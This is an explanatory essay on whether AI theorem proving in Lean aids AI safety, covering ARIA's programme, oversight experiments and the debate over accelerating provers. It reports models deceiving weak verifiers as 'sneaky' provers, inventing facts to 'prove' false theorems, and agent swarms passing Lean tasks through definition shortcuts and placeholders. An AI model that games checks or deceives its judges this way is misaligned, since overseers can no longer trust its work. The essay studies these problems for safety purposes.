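The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, backs the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In early 2024, the original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in critical industries. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

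The programme has since dropped much of that plan. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop. ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project and moved the money into open-source tools for modelling and verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a second phase of projects on physical systems because developers' open release of high-risk AI had disproved an assumption behind it. Ammann, now the director, writes that early international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

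The new focus is cybersecurity, where a program's specification can be far more exact than a model of society. Some evidence that this approach works comes from HACMS, an earlier US military research programme in which attackers tested verified components, including seL4, on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. The components withstood the attacks.

SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the budget for the new projects at £20 million. Each team can receive between £2.5 million and £3.5 million, according to IUK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and works in eight-week cycles. A separate team of attackers tests the results in every cycle. If the attackers break a component whose proof is valid, the most likely cause is a gap in its specification or in its assumptions about the environment, which people remain responsible for even when proofs become cheaper. The programme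 ends in late 2027.

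## Does advancing AI theorem proving make AI safer?

ARIA funds better proof tools as a safety measure, but most developers of AI provers have other aims, such as solving mathematical problems or selling verified software. Their work could still make AI safer, because researchers can use formal mathematics to test ways of supervising AI, and people don't have to take a machine-checked result on trust. The same work might also make AI more capable in general, which would leave less time to make it safe.

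### Formal mathematics as a test of oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't judge unaided. Lean largely solves this problem for proofs, because its small kernel can check arguments that no person could have found. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, argues that with formalization, people only need to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), another post on the site, concludes that nobody needs to judge written proofs once the statement is in Lean, because an agent can write the formal proof.

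Proof assistants such as Lean can't check most of what people want from AI. A legal opinion or a research plan goes to an evaluator who may be less capable than its author, and usually nobody can measure how often the evaluator is wrong. In mathematics, researchers can measure this by giving an evaluator a written proof without Lean's result, then comparing the evaluator's verdict with that result.

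### Training a judge that never sees Lean

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean's verdicts both to train a judge and to grade it. They took about 17,800 formal theorem statements, many of them in algebra, inequalities and number theory, and had a Claude model try once to prove each one. Claude wrote every step both as a sentence of prose and as a line of Lean. They withheld Lean's feedback because Claude would have used it to fix its mistakes, and they wanted genuine mistakes to label.

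Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the model makes a common student error:

| Step | Prose | Lean's response to the paired line | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Since a is even, a = 2w for some w | Accepts it | Correct |
| 2 | Since b is even, b = 2w | Rejects it | Incorrect |
| 3 | So a + b = 4w, which is even | Irrelevant after the first failure | Incorrect |

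Step 2 is wrong because b may be twice some other number.

Lean can also reject a line whose mathematics is correct, for instance because the model misused a tactic. A second model therefore reads the error message, gets one chance to fix the syntax, and classifies any remaining failure. The group kept an incorrect proof only if the second model attributed the proof's first failure to a mathematical error. This left 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with about 152,000 labelled steps.

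The judge is Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. It reads only the prose, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. The group trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method common among provers, using the reward

r = 0.7 · R + 0.3 · V

where V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. If the proof contains an error, R is the share of correct steps that the judge labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the proof is correct, R is 1 when the judge approves every step and 0 otherwise. In the example, a judge that flags only step 3 has R = 1 × 1/2 and earns 0.65. A judge that flags all three steps has R = 0 and earns only 0.3, so it can't do well by condemning everything.

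These are the results, with each benchmark's own measure in per cent:

| Judge | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean's labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
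| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

The first column is the share of 200 held-out proofs in which the judge labelled every step correctly. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench scores average accuracy on right proofs with accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing would give about 50%. The untrained model scores below 50% on Hard2Verify, perhaps because unreadable answers count as wrong.

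Lean's "correct" labels are much more reliable than its "incorrect" labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs from the unfiltered set without seeing the labels, and it gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. They then removed the kinds of failure that mostly concerned the Lean code. Even in the two largest kinds they kept, Opus 5 had judged 26 of 60 rejected steps sound. Opus 5 may have missed some real errors, but they think most of these steps were good mathematics with faulty Lean.

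This affects how much the first column can show. All four commercial models the group tested disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs, and some of those labels may be wrong. A small judge could gain on this benchmark by learning when Lean tends to reject a line. The gains on other groups' benchmarks are better evidence that the judge learned something about proofs, particularly the rise from 53.8% to 66.4% on olympiad-level work. Its choice of the best olympiad proof also improved as the number of candidates grew, while the judge trained on human labels stayed close to chance. But it did worse than that judge on ProcessBench, and it is still wrong about a third of the time on IMO-GradingBench.

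### Other experiments with weak judges

An earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), included human judges and used school arithmetic problems with known answers. A large model played either a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, or a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier trained on both kinds of solution, and training alternated between the two models.

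Over the training rounds, people working under time limits became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. How easily a small model can check a solution is therefore a fair guide to how easily people can, but the same training also produces a better deceiver. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in checkable form, much as some provers find an argument in prose and then formalize it.

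Kirchner and colleagues call a verifier sound if it rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. They could only test their verifiers against a limited set of attacks. Lean's kernel, by contrast, is close to sound against any prover.

Debate is another method meant for questions without a kernel. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested it on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the right answer is available to a program but not to the judge. One model proposes a solution, a second agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model acts as judge. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

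Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings can only suggest this explanation. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. Rebuttals added no measurable improvement, so a single independent critique may be enough.

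Weak judges do better still when they have a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models agreed with the correct pass or fail grade about as often as frontier models did, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. But these judges could compare each proof with a reference solution, which doesn't exist for a new result.

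A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), most oversight studies test whether a judge rejects a flawed solution, and far fewer test whether it found the real flaw. Step labels from Lean make it possible to test whether the judge found the real flaw, as long as the labels are correct.

### What fails to transfer

Researchers hope that a judge trained where answers are checkable will remain reliable where they aren't. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) gives some support for this within mathematics, reporting that evaluators trained on easy problems could guide models on harder ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend their method to fields where a machine can check parts of an argument. Elasky and colleagues call transfer to fields with no such check an untested hypothesis.

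Those fields lack several things that make the experiments possible, starting with a formal question. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that no machine can supply one. To check that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q, a program needs a formal version of Q to compare with S. That version also needs checking against Q, and so on, until a person decides that some formal object means what was intended. In mathematics this decision usually covers a few lines, but when the question is whether an AI's advice is manipulative, nearly all the difficulty is in that decision.

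The problems that Lean can check aren't a representative sample even of mathematics. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether Lean can represent the question well, and whether the prover can settle it within its budget. Researchers get a formal verdict only when the last two conditions hold, which favours short problems in fields that Mathlib covers. A judge's accuracy on those problems may not predict its accuracy on others well.

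In mathematics, a prover's advantage over the judge is in reasoning, and every claim follows from axioms that the judge has too. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people is likely to lie less in computation than in facts that it has learned and people haven't. If a model recommends a drug because of patterns in millions of records, a judge can't confirm those patterns by checking the logic.

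A deductive proof fails if any step fails, so it makes sense to label everything after the first error incorrect. But a historical or medical argument may rest on ten pieces of evidence and still hold without one of them. An AI judge trained on proofs could learn to reject such arguments too readily.

### The case for speeding up theorem proving

The main argument for faster progress is that provers reduce how much people must trust a model's reasoning. Tegmark and Omohundro held this view in 2023, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) makes the same point about unsupervised research, where "nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, only the checker".

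Models give people reason to distrust their proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), models were asked to prove a theorem about networks that was false in one direction. Several invented facts to prove it. GPT-5 Pro noticed that the theorem was false, then wrote a "proof" of a different false statement. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that on BrokenMath, a benchmark of corrupted theorems, the best model wrote a "proof" of the false statement about 29% of the time. Lean's kernel would reject all of these proofs.

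The benefit depends on people using the kernel properly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes one swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed by using a shortcut in a definition, and another study in which an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder. Developers must also choose to formalize their results. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had formalized 300 of the 719 results in its October collection.

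The other argument is that theorem proving can make software more secure, and so harder for a capable AI to attack. ARIA is currently betting on this approach, and the evidence on cheap proofs supports it for programs with short, well-reviewed specifications. However, *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* points out that several AI safety proposals now rely on formal methods, and its author bets that within a year an incorrect formal proof will survive scrutiny by both AI and people.

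### The case against

*differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against trying to help safety research by speeding up AI abilities that might be useful for it. The post is mainly about philosophy and other messy reasoning, not theorem proving. According to the post, Greenblatt and Stastny hold the opposing view that it would be good for AI to become able to automate safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones.

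The post's first objection is that the same weaknesses hold back both safety research and AI development in general, above all poor reasoning where there is no ground truth. Theorem proving has ground truth, so progress in it does less to fix this weakness. Such progress is therefore less harmful by the post's standards, but also less useful for the hardest parts of safety research, which are about deciding what to prove.

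A second objection is that speeding up AI as a whole leaves everyone else less time to develop safety techniques, build ways to monitor computing power or argue for a pause. The objection applies to theorem proving if training on proofs improves other abilities.

The author also expects trustworthiness, not skill, to limit how much research people can hand over to AI. Theorem proving largely avoids this problem, because whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on the prover's motives. The problem remains when the model also writes the definitions and the statement, since a dishonest or careless model could then prove the wrong thing.

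### Does training on proofs improve other abilities?

The post cites models that were trained on logic puzzles and then improved on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. The puzzles weren't formal proofs, but the result makes transfer plausible. The LeanPRM judge is more direct evidence because labels from Lean made it better at reading prose, although that improvement was still within mathematics.

Provers can also help train ordinary reasoning models. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a vote among a model's sampled answers picks a candidate, and a second system translates the question and the candidate into Lean and tries to prove the result, so training needs no answer key. Better provers would extend this to more questions. *Seed-Prover 1.5* recommends training models to work as agents in Lean because the feedback is reliable. Planning a long task and recovering from errors would be useful almost anywhere,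 but the paper's argument is about proving theorems.

Other results suggest that the skill is narrow. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to solve 19,200 mathematics problems, and it became no better at checking proofs, though the model was small and the training run short. In *MathAdv* (2026), plain-English hints could help general models write Lean proofs but could interfere with specialized provers, which seem to depend more on learned formal patterns. The specialized provers that did badly on combinatorics on words also performed poorly on tasks just outside their training.

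Recently the transfer has been more visible in the other direction, from general ability to formal proof. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi describes how a general OpenAI model found new results on ten open problems in August 2026 and then formalized each in Lean. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, which excludes the cost of developing Astra and, as thezvi points out, of failed attempts.

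So a specialized prover probably adds little to general AI, while a large laboratory that uses Lean to reward its main model may add more. The LessWrong post says that examples of narrow abilities improving without a more general mechanism would change its author's mind. Specialized provers are a partial example, because their skills look narrow but their training methods, such as reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, are general. None of these studies trained the same model with and without formal proofs and then tested it outside mathematics, so the size of the effect is unknown.

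### Who builds provers, and who pays

If companies would build provers anyway, a safety funder who pays for another one changes little. Most of the dates below come from the Lean FRO's timeline.

| Date | Organization | What happened | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Lean FRO | Non-profit founded to develop Lean | Donors, including the Sloan Foundation and Simons Foundation International |
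| June 2024 | Harmonic | Company launched; it makes Aristotle | Private; gave to the Lean FRO in February 2026 |
| December 2024 | AI for Math Fund | Grants for AI and mathematics tools | Philanthropy |
| 2025 | expMath, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA | Research on AI for pure mathematics | US government |
| July 2025 | Lean FRO and Mathlib Initiative | $5 million each | Alex Gerko, founder of XTX Markets |
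| September 2025 | Math Inc. | Gauss finished the prime number theorem project | Private |
| October 2025 | Axiom | Company launched | Private |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | AlphaProof Nexus announced | Company funds |
| June 2026 | Pramaana Labs | Launched publicly with $27 million for Lean verification | Khosla Ventures |
| July 2026 | Lean FRO | Largest single donation in its history | Amazon |
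| August 2026 | OpenAI | Lean proofs for ten research problems | Company funds |
| October 2026 | Yau Laboratory Alliance | Eight Chinese institutions, aiming for over 1,000 scientists | Research institutions |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis | Company funds |

Proving itself is not neglected. According to the Lean wager, formal methods now attract tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in venture capital, and the strongest provers are general models that laboratories build for many other purposes. An extra prover funded by a safety charity would therefore bring forward neither the benefits nor the dangers by much, which weakens both sides of the argument about speeding things up. The LessWrong post makes the related point that people can't easily claim both that their work will greatly advance a useful ability and that laboratories have already made all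 the easy advances.

The shared infrastructure has much less money. The Mathlib Initiative began with $5 million, and the Lean FRO began a five-year mission in 2023, according to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*. Both serve the companies and anyone who wants to check the companies' claims. Amazon's and Harmonic's donations show that companies will pay for some of this infrastructure, but they have less reason to pay outsiders to review what their theorems mean. Gerko has warned that there aren't enough mathematicians to process the results AI already produces, thezvi reports. A safety funder would probably make more difference by paying for independent checkers, careful definitions and human review, which add little to general AI ability, than by paying for another prover.

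### Is the Riemann proof a warning sign?

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagined an AI that turns the solar system into a computer in order to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, as Understanding AI recalls. When the proof came, Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce something that is. thezvi quotes his argument in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

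Understanding AI also considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive, with AI strongest at the deductive end. Theoretical computer science has also had several major AI results, whereas an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens on quantum gravity without getting a realistic theory. The writer thinks this is because physics ultimately relies on experiment.

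How much of the proof was Claude's work also matters. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines achieve together what neither could alone. Alpöge's account fits this only in part. He says he was combining two ideas from a simplified "toy setting" and guided the work to the analogous situation in the full problem, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had independently written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI. The draft still has gaps, but if he can fill them,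 one person could have proved the theorem without AI, and Claude's proof is weaker evidence of superhuman ability.

The proof came much earlier than forecasters on Metaculus had expected. Their estimate was in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. thezvi hardly changed his view of AI, because earlier mathematical results had already persuaded him. He also reproduces a forecast by Claude, which estimated a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and dismissed anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. A model's own estimate of what AI can do is evidently a poor early warning.

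thezvi objects to treating mathematics as a special case, since AI is now, in his view, also superhuman at coding and computer security. Those fields resemble mathematics in one respect, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and an attack either works or fails. Yudkowsky and Defector therefore agree on more than their tones suggest. Both expect AI to advance fastest where there is a clear test, and they differ on how much of the world that covers.

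AI research falls in between. It is easy to measure whether new code trains a model faster, and progress there would fit Yudkowsky's warning. Choosing a research direction is much harder to test, because the result may take months of expensive computing and still be ambiguous. The Riemann proof is strong evidence of ability on tasks with easily measured results, but weaker evidence of ability to choose research directions, since Alpöge supplied much of the early judgement.
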